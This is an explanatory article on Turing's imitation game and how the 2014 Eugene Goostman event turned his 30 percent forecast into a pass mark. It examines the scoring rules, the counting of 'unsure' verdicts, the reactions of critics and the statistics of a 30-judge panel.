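# How the Turing test was weakened in practice: the 2014 Eugene Goostman claim, the Loebner Prize and the AI effect

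## What Turing proposed and what he predicted

On 8 June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had become the first computer program to pass the Turing test, according to *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The claim rested on how the organisers interpreted one sentence in Turing's 1950 paper.

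The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human through written conversation. It is named after Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who published a formal model of computation in 1936 and later worked on early computers in Manchester. Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced it with a question about a party game he called the imitation game.

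### The game and its criterion

Turing first described the game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) play against an interrogator (C), who sits in another room and knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, for example, he can describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, however, because the man can type the same words.

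Then a machine takes the man's place. The interrogator, whom later writers usually call the judge, now has to tell a machine from a person. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote the introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, states as a rule that the hidden human must help the judge make the correct identification. A person who chats idly or pretends to be a robot is therefore not doing the job that Turing gave to B.

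Turing put almost no limits on the questions. His examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764, which the witness answers after about thirty seconds with 105621. The correct total is 105721, and a machine in the game is allowed to be slow and wrong in this way. Players may brag about their strength or looks, but the judge cannot ask for a demonstration. In a longer example, the judge questions a witness about its own sonnet, asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The judge then brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, and the witness has to explain why Christmas is not a typical winter's day. Each question follows up the previous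 answer, as in an oral examination, a comparison Turing made himself.

Turing's criterion of success compares two error rates. He asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" with the machine in the game as with a man and a woman. The machine plays well enough if the interrogator's error rate is about the same as in the man-woman game, or higher. The criterion sets no fixed percentage. If men fool the interrogator in 20 percent of games, the machine has to do so in about 20 percent or more. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called the man-woman game a red herring. Copeland replies that it is part of the scoring, because without it nobody knows what rate the machine has to reach.

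Turing was less careful about who plays B. In the opening section the machine takes the man's part against a woman, and some commentators have concluded that it must impersonate a woman. Later in the paper a man plays B. Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a test of female impersonation, and Turing's later remarks, in which the machine has to pass for a man or imitate a brain, support him. On that reading, though, Turing never explained why a man's success rate at passing for a woman should set the standard for a machine passing for a person, which is a different deception.

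### The forecast

The 2014 claim is based on a prediction at the start of section 6, after Turing has explained digital computers and before he answers nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. He believes that in about fifty years programmers will be able to make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, will tell the machine from the person at most 70 percent of the time. In other words, the interrogator will be wrong at least 30 percent of the time.

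The surrounding text leaves little doubt that this is a forecast. Turing follows it with another belief about the end of the century, that people will by then speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He then defends publishing conjectures, provided the author distinguishes them from proved facts. In section 7 he admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and says that the only really satisfactory support will come from waiting for the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". An experiment can confirm a prediction about how well machines will play, but it cannot confirm a pass mark, because a pass mark is a rule set in advance.

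The details also look like an engineer's estimate. Turing expected the job to need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, roughly 6,000 times the Manchester computer's 165,000. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. At that rate they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, close to the storage figure.

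Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised the 2014 event, grant in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015) that the sentence reads more like a prediction, but they still adopt it as the standard a machine must meet. Copeland argued in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that using it this way confuses the prediction with Turing's statement of what counts as passing.

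A machine could fulfil Turing's prediction without meeting the criterion of section 1, or the reverse. Judges would be right half the time by guessing, so at 70 percent they still identify the machine far more often than not. Whether a 30 percent error rate would meet the criterion depends on *h*, for which Turing gave no estimate. If men fooled interrogators in only a quarter of games, a machine that did so in 30 percent would meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also distinguishes the empirical question of whether computers can reach the forecast level from the conceptual question of whether reaching it would show any degree of thought.

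### The 1952 broadcast

Turing described a revised version of the test two years later. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing and Braithwaite (1952) discussed machine thought on BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In this version, a jury replaces the single interrogator. The machine has to pretend to be a man, and it passes only if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, who should not be experts about machines. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes it questions a real man instead of a machine.

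This version looks like a single test, in which the judge questions one hidden party and decides whether it is human. The 1950 game is a paired test, with a machine and a person side by side. An organiser who prefers single tests can therefore cite Turing's own words, but the judge then has no hidden human to compare directly with the machine. "Considerable proportion" is also vaguer than anything in the 1950 paper. It need not mean half, so it gives some support to people who would accept a pass mark below chance, but it is not a source for the figure of 30 percent.

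The jury also helps explain the phrase "average interrogator" in the 1950 paper, which is puzzling because nobody can recruit an average interrogator as such. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the phrase refers mainly to a mathematical abstraction, the pooled judgment of many people, and that the test is statistical from the start. If that is right, a single expert's verdict carries very little weight, whether the expert was fooled or saw through the program at once.

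Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, examined the surviving BBC script in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. In the script, Turing allows the machine to use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. The judge may ask anything, and the questions, like those in a law court, don't really have to be questions. Turing was much more cautious about timing than in his 1950 paper, where his forecast pointed to about 2000. He now said it would be "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later, before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred".

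Proudfoot argues that the later figure refutes the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the turn of the century. It probably does, since the simplest way to reconcile the dates is to suppose that in 1950 he had an easier task in mind, a five-minute test in which the judge could still be right up to 70 percent of the time. The choice of topics cannot be the whole difference, because the 1950 game was also open to almost any subject. Turing may instead have grown more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 found him reluctant to talk along the lines of the paper and suspected that a poor reception had made him "excessively cautious". Either way, the forecast is a bad definition of success, because it describes something easier than the full test or is a guess that Turing soon revised.

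### What the test is for

Scholars who agree about most of Turing's wording still disagree about what kind of proposal he was making, which matters to anyone who wants to stage the imitation game.

Copeland reads the test as a criterion for thinking and denies that it is a definition. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might think in its own way and yet fail to pass for a man, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game satisfactorily. Copeland concludes that success is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing unaided is sufficient but not necessary for being alive.

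The standard objection to the claim that passing the test is sufficient for thinking dates from 1956, when the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that holds a table of every conversation that could fit into the time allowed. The machine passes by looking up its replies, and presumably does not think. Copeland answers that the table would be astronomically large, so the example describes a possible world very unlike ours. It would therefore refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every possible world, but not the claim that any machine that plays the game well in the actual world is thinking. This answer is sound against the complete table, but weaker against a program that passes with a modest stock of evasions because the judges have little time, since such a program could exist in our world.

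An organiser who wants to draw Copeland's conclusion has to keep Turing's conditions, including searching questions and a hidden human who tries to help the interrogator. They also have to measure *h* or find a defensible substitute. A machine's failure would not settle whether it thinks.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of papers on the test, treats it as a standard of indistinguishability. Just as one can check whether an object is a metre long by comparing it with something that is, one can check whether a machine is intelligent by comparing it with a person in verbal behaviour, which Turing thought was the relevant respect. In Shieber's version, the judge questions both parties for an "appropriately lengthy" stretch, says which is the machine, and repeats the exercise many times. Under this parity standard, the machine passes if the judge does no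 better than random guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time.

The 50 percent threshold has the advantage of being a definite number that does not depend on how well men impersonate women, but it is not quite what Turing wrote. With a truthful woman helping the interrogator, *h* may well be below 50 percent, in which case Turing's own criterion is more lenient. Shieber also holds that a machine cannot almost pass in any interesting sense, so a 30 percent error rate would count as a failure rather than a partial success.

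Anyone who adopts the parity standard needs many tests. In 100 paired tests, a judge who guesses will usually be right between 40 and 60 times, and a judge with a slight real ability to spot the machine can easily score in the same range. With 400 tests, the range for guessing narrows to about 45 to 55 percent. An organiser who runs only a few tests and finds no clear difference from chance has made the standard easier to meet without changing the rule.

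Shieber also calls the test a thought experiment, but Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, centres his interpretation on this idea. He counts four line-ups in the 1950 paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. He compares these changes with a method described by the physicist Ernst Mach, in which a thinker varies the conditions of an imagined case step by step, for instance by dropping a stone from greater and greater heights until the stone is the moon. The changes look sloppy to a critic who expects an experimental protocol. Turing never fixed the number of interrogators. He raised the suggestion of running the experiment straight away and compiling statistics, and his short answer was that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones then available. Gonçalves reads the 30 percent figure together with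 the belief about public opinion that follows it, as a rough round number for a change in how people would talk about machines.

Gonçalves also suggests that Turing got the idea of the hidden human from his opponent Jefferson. In a lecture in June 1949, Jefferson imagined a mechanical tortoise that might fool a credulous onlooker, but which a real tortoise would soon find a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing adopted this method of setting the real thing beside the imitation. The logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, remembered him reading passages of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and thought he meant it more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy.

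All this is strong evidence that Turing was not drawing up the rules of a competition, but weaker evidence that he never meant anyone to play the game. He wrote of doing the experiment at the end of the century, and in 1952 he added a jury and repeated judgments, which are odd refinements for a purely illustrative device. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) takes "doing the experiment" to mean building a learning machine that can answer unrestricted questions indistinguishably from a chosen type of human. It also states that large language models now enable machines to pass the test. This fits poorly with Gonçalves's statement a year earlier that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test, a conclusion he drew from Turing's remarks against machines specially coached for the game.

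If Gonçalves is right, organisers have to defend their time limit and pass mark on the merits, because Turing did not prescribe either. They would also have to exclude any program written to win.

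## The 2014 Royal Society event and its announcement

In Saint Petersburg in 2001, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began work on Eugene Goostman, the chatbot behind the 2014 claim. Its persona is a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who owns a guinea pig. Veselov reasoned that a boy of that age could claim to know anything without being expected to know everything. Little about the software is public. The Russian company iFree owned it, and Veselov could not give the organisers details when they questioned the developers before the event.

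Eugene had a long contest record by then. It shared second place in the 2001 Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest modelled on the Turing test, and came second again in 2005 and 2008. In June 2012 it won a contest at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a wartime codebreaker. It scored 29.17 percent, less than one point short of the 30 percent mark, in a contest where judges could also answer "unsure". Warwick and Shah, who had also organised the 2012 contest, brought the same five programs back in 2014 to face a new set of people.

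### How the tests ran

The event took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, ending on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes the design. Thirty judges and thirty hidden humans took part across six sessions, with five judges and five hidden humans in each. All five programs played in every session. Each session had five rounds, and every judge held one paired test per round, so by the end each judge had met all five programs and all five hidden humans in that session once. There were 150 paired tests in total, or 300 conversations. Eugene played in 30 of the tests, one with each judge.

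A judge saw two message boxes side by side and could type into either at any time. Both conversations shared the same five minutes, and the software discarded any sentence left unfinished when time ran out. Judges could raise any topic within the bounds of courtesy. They knew each pair consisted of one human and one machine, and the organisers checked that they understood this.

Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, report that the judges sat in a public area, where visitors followed their conversations on large screens. The hidden humans sat in a closed room and never saw what the programs wrote. The judges were volunteers who had answered a call, among them a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of artificial intelligence, a member of the House of Lords and two actors. Warwick and Shah concede that most of the panel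 was very well educated and not really the "average interrogators" Turing had in mind. They had warned the judges that the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers of English, which must have made Eugene Goostman's persona, a boy from Odessa, more believable.

Warwick and Shah give conflicting accounts of whether the judges could reread the conversations before deciding. In their 2015 report they state that both transcripts stayed visible, but in their 2016 paper they write that the screen cut off and judges had to go by first impressions. The 2016 account is probably right, at least for 7 June, because Bennie Mols, a science writer who judged that day, recalled in Communications of the ACM that the screen turned blank when time ran out. A judge who cannot scroll back has less chance of noticing that a reply ignored the question.

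The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves and not to reveal their identity or personal information, and offered them no payment or other incentive. According to Mols, the rules also barred them from playing the fool or imitating a chatbot. In Turing's test, the hidden human is supposed to help the judge. The organisers did not give the hidden humans that task in 2014, and the ban on personal information ruled out some obvious ways of helping.

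In one transcript, a judge asked a hidden human outright whether he was a computer. He answered "What do you think?", then suggested that he might be a foreigner, and when the judge proposed that he was a cyborg he replied "maybe who knows". The judge still marked him as human, but also marked Eugene, in the other box, as human. Another hidden human, whose opponent was a program called JFred, twice told the judge that they didn't know their own name, perhaps because they took the instruction about identity too literally. The judge decided that this person was a machine and that JFred was a man, probably an American. Warwick and Shah also found that the hidden humans' conversations were on average much shorter than the programs', though someone trying to help the judge would presumably have written more.

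### The score sheet and the count

At the end of each test, the judge marked each hidden party separately as human, machine or unsure. A judge who chose "machine" also gave a score out of 100 for how human the conversation had seemed. A judge who chose "human" recorded whether the person seemed male or female, a native speaker or not, and a child, teenager or adult.

In Turing's test, the interrogator has to say which party is the human and which is the machine, so identifying one identifies the other. The 2014 judges could mark both parties as human or both as machines, and several did, although they knew that one was human and the other a machine. They could also answer "unsure". Warwick and Shah counted a test in the machine's favour whenever the judge did not mark the machine as a machine, so "unsure" counted the same as "human". Under this rule, Eugene's misidentification rate was 10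 out of 30, or 33 percent.

Warwick and Shah discuss the ten verdicts one by one but do not total them by type. The table gives those totals and also includes the twenty tests in which the judge identified Eugene correctly.

| Judge's mark for Eugene | Hidden human marked "human" | Hidden human marked "machine" | Hidden human marked "unsure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
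| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

Six of the 30 judges, or 20 percent, decided that Eugene was human. Twenty-three of them, or 77 percent, recognised the real person in the other box.

The University of Reading's announcement, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), credited Eugene with convincing 33 percent of the judges that it was human. It gave the pass rule as a computer being "mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time". Eugene failed by that wording, because only 20 percent of the judges mistook it for a human. The 33 percent figure is accurate only as the share of judges who did not identify the machine, including those who answered "unsure". Even by that count, Eugene needed all four "unsure" marks to pass, because one fewer would have left it with nine judges, or exactly 30 percent.

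Warwick and Shah call their rule strict, and it is stricter than one alternative they discuss, which counts a judge as right only if they identify both parties correctly. Two judges marked both Eugene and the hidden human as machines, and a third identified Eugene but was unsure about the human. Adding these three brings the total to 13 wrong identifications, or 43 percent. Warwick and Shah rejected this count because it credits a program when the person beside it does poorly. Their reason seems right, but the same worry applies to "unsure" verdicts, since a judge who cannot decide has not taken the program for a person.

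In Turing's game, the judge has to say which party is which. The judges in 2014 did not, but their marks allow a rough estimate of the result if they had. Seventeen got the pair right and two got it exactly the wrong way round. Four more gave the parties different marks that pointed towards an answer, three towards the right one and one towards the wrong one. The remaining seven gave both parties the same mark, and all seven would have had to choose wrongly for Eugene to reach ten wrong identifications. If they had tossed coins, the total would probably have been six or seven out of 30, a little over 20 percent, which is close to the share who marked Eugene as human. This is only a reconstruction, since judges who have to choose may think harder.

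One of the ten verdicts is uncertain. According to both of the organisers' 2015 papers, Judge 3, whom they describe as an expert on machines and robotics, marked Eugene as human. Warwick and Shah's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* instead reports that this judge was unsure about both parties, which would make the split five and five and leave only 17 percent of judges convinced. The same chapter gives the alternative count as 45 percent, compared with 43 percent in 2015. No whole number of judges out of 30 comes to 45 percent, so the earlier papers are probably more reliable.

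The scoring rule counted "unsure" for the machine, so a program could score without any judge marking it as human. Among the other programs, Elbot scored 27 percent, JFred 20, Ultra Hal 13 and Cleverbot 7. Elbot's persona is a robot, and in these tests it produced lines about its emotion-processor, yet the number of judges who failed to identify it was only two lower than for Eugene. Warwick and Shah report that no judge marked Cleverbot as human, so both of its points came from "unsure". In one of those tests Cleverbot sent nothing, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge typed six lines, received six blanks and marked it unsure. In their paper on silence and the meaning of a pass, Warwick and Shah describe this case and accept that a program could in theory pass by never replying, or because someone had switched it off. They present this as a quirk of Turing's test, but it owes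 at least as much to their own scoring rule, because Turing's interrogator could not answer "unsure".

They also see a steady improvement in the best program's score from 2008 through 2012 to 2014. The score rose by about four percentage points between the last two events. With 30 judges, each judge's verdict counts for more than three points, so one judge deciding differently would account for most of the rise.

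### The announcement

In a press release on 8 June, the day after the final session, the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test "for the very first time". Warwick was then a visiting professor at Reading and deputy vice-chancellor for research at Coventry University. He expected people to object that other programs had already passed. He answered that this event involved more simultaneous tests than any before it and was independently verified. He also said, and considered it crucial, that the organisers had not fixed the questions or topics in advance.

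The last point has some force against the first Loebner contest, in 1991, whose organisers told judges to keep to one topic per contestant. The others concern the size and conduct of the event. John Barnden, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, led the verification with two researchers from RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on robotics regulation and Reading's partner in the event. They checked the judges' scores, which can establish that ten judges did not mark Eugene as a machine but can't justify counting "unsure" as "human".

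Warwick also presented the result as a warning about cybercrime, since a program that people mistake for someone they trust could be used against them. In the same release, Veselov called the result "a remarkable achievement" and said the team had improved the part of the program that manages dialogue.

The early version of the release described Eugene as a supercomputer. The university later changed this to "computer programme" and added an undated note about the change. It kept the claim of a first-ever pass and the 33 percent figure.

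News organisations covered the story immediately. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* reported that Eugene had convinced a third of its conversation partners, possibly meeting Turing's definition of a thinking machine. The Wikipedia page on the Turing test, which usually received two or three thousand views a day, received 71,578 on 9 June. By 10 June the coverage included scepticism. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) summarised the claim and the complaints about the supercomputer label and the child persona, but wrongly placed the event in Reading instead of London.

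David Auerbach, writing in Slate (2014), wondered whether computers were getting smarter or people dumber. He also pointed out that the organisers had released neither the transcripts nor the current version of the program. Warwick said the transcripts would appear in academic papers, with commentary. Until then, nobody outside the event could separate the "unsure" marks from the "human" ones. The critics therefore argued over what a score of 33 percent meant and assumed that a third of the judges had thought Eugene was human.

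### The objections of the first days

Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, made most of the main objections in interviews that the university collected in *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He argued that Turing never set 30 percent as a boundary, that five minutes is too short, and that giving the program a Ukrainian child's persona bent the rules from the start. He added that Eugene was a chatbot that scans for keywords and pulls stock replies from a database, not a supercomputer. He thought it "a great shame" that the media had reported a pass, because it devalued serious research.

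Shanahan also denied that the result was a first. He pointed to PARRY, a 1972 chatbot that played a person with schizophrenia and, by his figures, fooled 48 percent of the psychiatrists who assessed it. Warwick had in effect already answered such examples by counting only unrestricted conversations as a true Turing test. By that definition, Eugene's result was a first because of the contest's format, which doesn't show that Eugene was a better program than its predecessors.

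On 10 June Shieber, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), applied his parity standard and noted that the judges had identified Eugene most of the time. He also objected to the time limit and to techniques he traced to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, and concluded that there was nothing new to see. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Turing Testing and the Game of Life* (2014), had a much more demanding test in mind, and wrote that nobody was close to designing a system that can do everything a person with a mind can do. Almost no chatbot contest would meet Harnad's standard. Shieber's is easier to apply to the 2014 figures, and Eugene fell well short of it however they are counted.

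In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Eugene with the exchange about Mr Pickwick and Christmas in Turing's paper, and judged Turing's dialogue to be at a vastly higher level. He then questioned an online version of the program, which gave no answer when he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger. Aaronson blamed Warwick and journalists who had repeated the claim uncritically, but not Veselov, the program's creator, whose comments had reached him through mutual acquaintances. Veselov said that the conditions of the contest had "made it simpler" and that there was "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise". These comments differed noticeably from his statement in the press release two days earlier.

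Mols, who was in the building when Warwick announced the result, reported that there was no big party. He thought most people knew that this was nothing like the supercomputer Deep Blue beating world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

### The organisers' later statements

The transcripts appeared a year later, in the paper that gives the count above. On 30 June 2015 Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped the judges* (2015) again described Eugene as the first computer to pass. In the paper, Warwick and Shah worded the result more carefully than the press release had, writing that the ten judges could not say for certain which party was the machine. That could include judges who were unsure. Warwick and Shah still concluded that Eugene was the first machine to pass the test "as set out by Alan Turing".

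In December 2015 Warwick and Shah replied to Shanahan. They read him as arguing that a machine cannot have passed because human-level AI is still far off, and they answered that the test does not measure human-level intelligence, so the lack of human-level AI does not show that no machine has passed. This is a fair reply to that argument, since Shanahan did put the two points side by side, but it does not address his other objections. On the 30 percent mark, they answered that Turing gave no other figures, and on the time limit, that the exact length made little difference to their argument.

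They also dismissed people who chat with an online bot, knowing what it is, and then announce that it is obviously a bot. The complaint applies to Aaronson's conversation if anyone treats it as a test result, because he knew he was talking to a bot. He had also admitted that a newer version might exist. But any judge at the Royal Society could have asked his question about the shoebox without knowing whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

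This defence made the pass a much smaller achievement. In the press release, Warwick called the Turing test the most iconic milestone in artificial intelligence and predicted that the result would go down in history. Eighteen months later, he and Shah described a pass as a sign that a machine may be reasonably effective at its own version of conversation for a short time.

Warwick and Shah (2016) went further in a book about their three contests, published that October. In *The Reaction to Turing2014*, they ask whether the experiments had produced the kind of thinking machine Turing might have envisaged, and answer "Of course not, … yet". They write that a stronger test would last longer than five minutes and require the machine to convince more than half of the judges. They attribute the majority requirement to Turing's views in 1952, although he did not ask for a majority in his broadcast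 that year.

Shah made the plainest concession that month, in a question-and-answer piece promoting the book. When the publisher asked whether a machine had passed the Turing test and why that would be significant, Shah (2016), in *Turing's Imitation Game*, began her answer with "No, not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged." She said the 2014 experiment "could be said to be the first challenge being overcome", meaning wrong identification by 30 percent of a panel. But even this, she added, depended on interpreting one statement in the 1950 paper while ignoring what Turing said before and after it. She thought no existing machine could play his game satisfactorily.

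Shah's answer is more than a remark about machine thought, because the question was about passing the test and her last qualification is close to what Shanahan and Aaronson had said in June 2014. But she did not retract the claim. She kept the idea that a first hurdle had been cleared, and she did not mention the press release or the difference between 33 and 20 percent. She was also speaking only for herself. Shah (2016) posted the same exchange on her own blog as *What is the Turing test?* and explained there that the publisher had put the questions to both authors and that these were her answers. In *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, a joint chapter that cites their papers from 2016, she and Warwick still wrote that a machine first passed the Turing test at the Royal Society in 2014, and that Turing himself had set the pass mark at 30 percent.

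## How a prediction became a 30 percent pass mark

Turing forecast at most a 70 percent chance of a correct identification. In a few steps, the Reading organisers derived from this a pass mark of 30 percent, which does not appear in the forecast itself.

The organisers first restated Turing's figure of at most 70 percent right as at least 30 percent wrong. The two are equivalent in Turing's game, where the interrogator has to say which party is which. The organisers then replaced an average interrogator's chance of being wrong with the share of wrong identifications made by a particular panel, and widened the meaning of "wrong". According to Warwick and Shah, a machine passes if interrogators get the identification wrong in more than 30 percent of its tests, where wrong means "not the right identification". This definition counts a judge who ticks an "unsure" box as wrong, although Turing's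 game does not allow that answer. Warwick and Shah present their version as a simpler way of putting Turing's sentence, but it turns his forecast into a rule for passing.

The two versions also differ when interrogators are wrong exactly 30 percent of the time, which fulfils Turing's forecast but falls short of the organisers' requirement of more than 30 percent. In 2014, nine misidentifications out of 30 would have met the forecast but not the organisers' rule.

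Turing's forecast turned into a rule over a few years. Reading hosted the Loebner Prize in October 2008, and Shah (2009), in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that one aim of the contest was to find out whether any program could achieve what Turing's sentence describes, which is a reasonable way to check a prediction. But Andrew (2009), in *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, a report on a meeting held alongside the contest, already described a "criterion of success" based on an early prediction. A year later, Shah and Warwick (2010), in *From the buzzing in Turing’s head to machine intelligence contests*, called deceiving 30 percent of a panel the "Turing criteria" and cited the page of the forecast in a footnote.

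In the abstract of another paper from 2010, *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, Shah and Warwick report that no machine in the 2008 contest achieved "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate". In the same sentence they mention his "modified prediction", made on the radio in 1952, that success would take at least a hundred years. They turned only his earlier prediction into a pass rate.

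The organisers set the 30 percent mark before they saw the 2014 scores. The University of Reading's *Computer or human* (2014), a press release dated 2 June, stated the rule five days before the main session and gave 29 percent as the closest any computer had come. After the event, Communications of the ACM, whose readers are mostly computing professionals, referred to "Turing's 30% criterion" and wrongly reported that Turing had proposed calling a machine "thinking" at that level.

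### Shieber's objection and the organisers' reply

Shieber had objected to this use of the forecast in his book on the test, and repeated the passage in 2014. He wrote that Turing was "predicting passage of a test much simpler than the Test", since both the 70 percent and the five minutes make it easier for the machine. He thought one could even argue that ELIZA had fulfilled the prediction in the 1960s. This is doubtful, because the people ELIZA fooled were not interrogators trying to choose between a program and a person, but his main objection doesn't depend on it. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also treat the five minutes and the 70 percent as a prediction separate from the criterion.

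The organisers answered that they had followed Turing's wording. The science writer Simon Singh complained to the university about its press release and published the replies in *University of Reading stands by its appalling Turing Test press release* (Singh, 2014). Shah quoted the forecast and wrote that it was "where the 30% pass rate interpretation comes from". She blamed the backlash on ignorance of what the test is and invited critics to stage their own experiments. Charles Heymann, the university's head of news, also defended the release, but he conceded that there was a debate, which the release had not mentioned, about whether the test is a real test or a thought experiment, "let alone whether there is a 'passmark'".

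The reply is correct about the numbers, since Turing did give the figures of 70 percent and five minutes for this game. But he also set a criterion, the comparison of error rates with the man-woman game, and the organisers left it out. Warwick and Shah's 2016 paper includes a table of Turing's conditions, which lists the number of judges and the number of tests in the paired game as "unspecified" and the pass criterion as "30% wrong identification of machine". The table has no entry for the comparison, although Turing describes it on the first pages of his paper.

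Shah and Warwick also had a practical reason for the time limit, besides Turing's wording. In a January blog post, Shah (2009) explained that they had proposed five minutes for the 2008 contest because they felt machines were not yet ready for the twenty-plus minutes that Hugh Loebner, the prize's sponsor, wanted. In their 2016 paper, they again called anything longer than five minutes too long for the technology of the day. They added that any test needs a starting point, and that organisers can make the conditions harder as machines improve. This is a better defence than the appeal to Turing. An easy first test is sensible for weak programs, provided that the organisers announce a pass as a pass of a first test.

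### Three pass marks on one set of verdicts

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the rule. Suppose 100 judges each hold one paired test with the same program. Sixty-six pick out the machine, 20 mistake it for the human, and 14 say they are unsure. The organiser then makes the 14 guess, and seven guess right, so the forced-choice totals are 73 right and 27 wrong. In a separate series of 100 man-woman games, the man fools the interrogator 25 times.

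| Rule | Program's score | Score needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent mark, "unsure" counts for the machine | 34 | more than 30 | Pass |
| 30 percent mark, only "human" counts for the machine | 20 | more than 30 | Fail |
| 30 percent mark, forced choice | 27 | more than 30 | Fail |
| Turing's comparison with the man-woman game | 27 | about 25 or more | Pass |
| Parity standard, forced choice | 27 | about 50 | Fail |

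The program passes Turing's own criterion because the men in this example are poor impersonators. If they had fooled the interrogator 40 times instead of 25, the program would have failed. The organisers could not have applied this criterion, because none of their three events included the man-woman game. The program falls far short of the parity standard.

The top and third rows differ only in how they count the 14 undecided judges. The effect can be much larger than it is here. A program that convinced nobody but left 31 judges in 100 undecided would score 31 percent and pass if "unsure" counted in its favour. If those 31 judges had to choose, about half would guess right, and the program would score 15 or 16 percent, about half the pass mark.

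Turing's prediction was for a game with two possible answers, in which an undecided interrogator still has an even chance of being right. Adding "unsure" as a third answer while keeping the 30 percent figure changes what that figure measures. Turing's wording does give the organisers' count some support, because a judge who ticks "unsure" has not succeeded in "making the right identification".

The "unsure" box is useful because a forced choice hides how many judges were guessing. A 30 percent error rate could occur if 40 of 100 judges knew the answer and the other 60 guessed at random. But the result is misleading when organisers count "unsure" as "human" in the announcement. Shah wrote in reply to Singh that ten of the 30 judges in 2014 thought they were talking to a human, although four of those ten had ticked "unsure".

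### Ten out of thirty

Even if one accepts the rule and the count, 30 tests are too few to show that a program's misidentification rate is above 30 percent. Turing's forecast concerns the chance that an average interrogator is right, and a panel of 30 gives only a rough estimate of it.

The usual calculation assumes that all judges are equally likely to fail to identify the program and that their verdicts are independent. Under these assumptions, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for 10 out of 30 is 17 to 53 percent, while the Wilson method, also common, gives 19 to 51 percent. The result is compatible with a program that escapes identification anywhere from about one time in six to half the time. For the six judges who marked Eugene as human, the exact interval is 8 to 39 percent.

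Now take a program whose true rate is 25 percent, which ought to fail. The probability that it nevertheless scores ten or more in 30 tests is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(30−k), summed from k = 10 to k = 30,

which comes to 0.197, or about one in five. The 2014 event had five programs, and it needed only one of them to pass. If all five had a true rate of 25 percent and their scores were independent, the probability of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.803⁵, or about 0.67. Two such events out of three would end with an announcement, though no program in them deserved one. A program sitting exactly on the line, with a true rate of 30 percent, would score ten or more 41 percent of the time.

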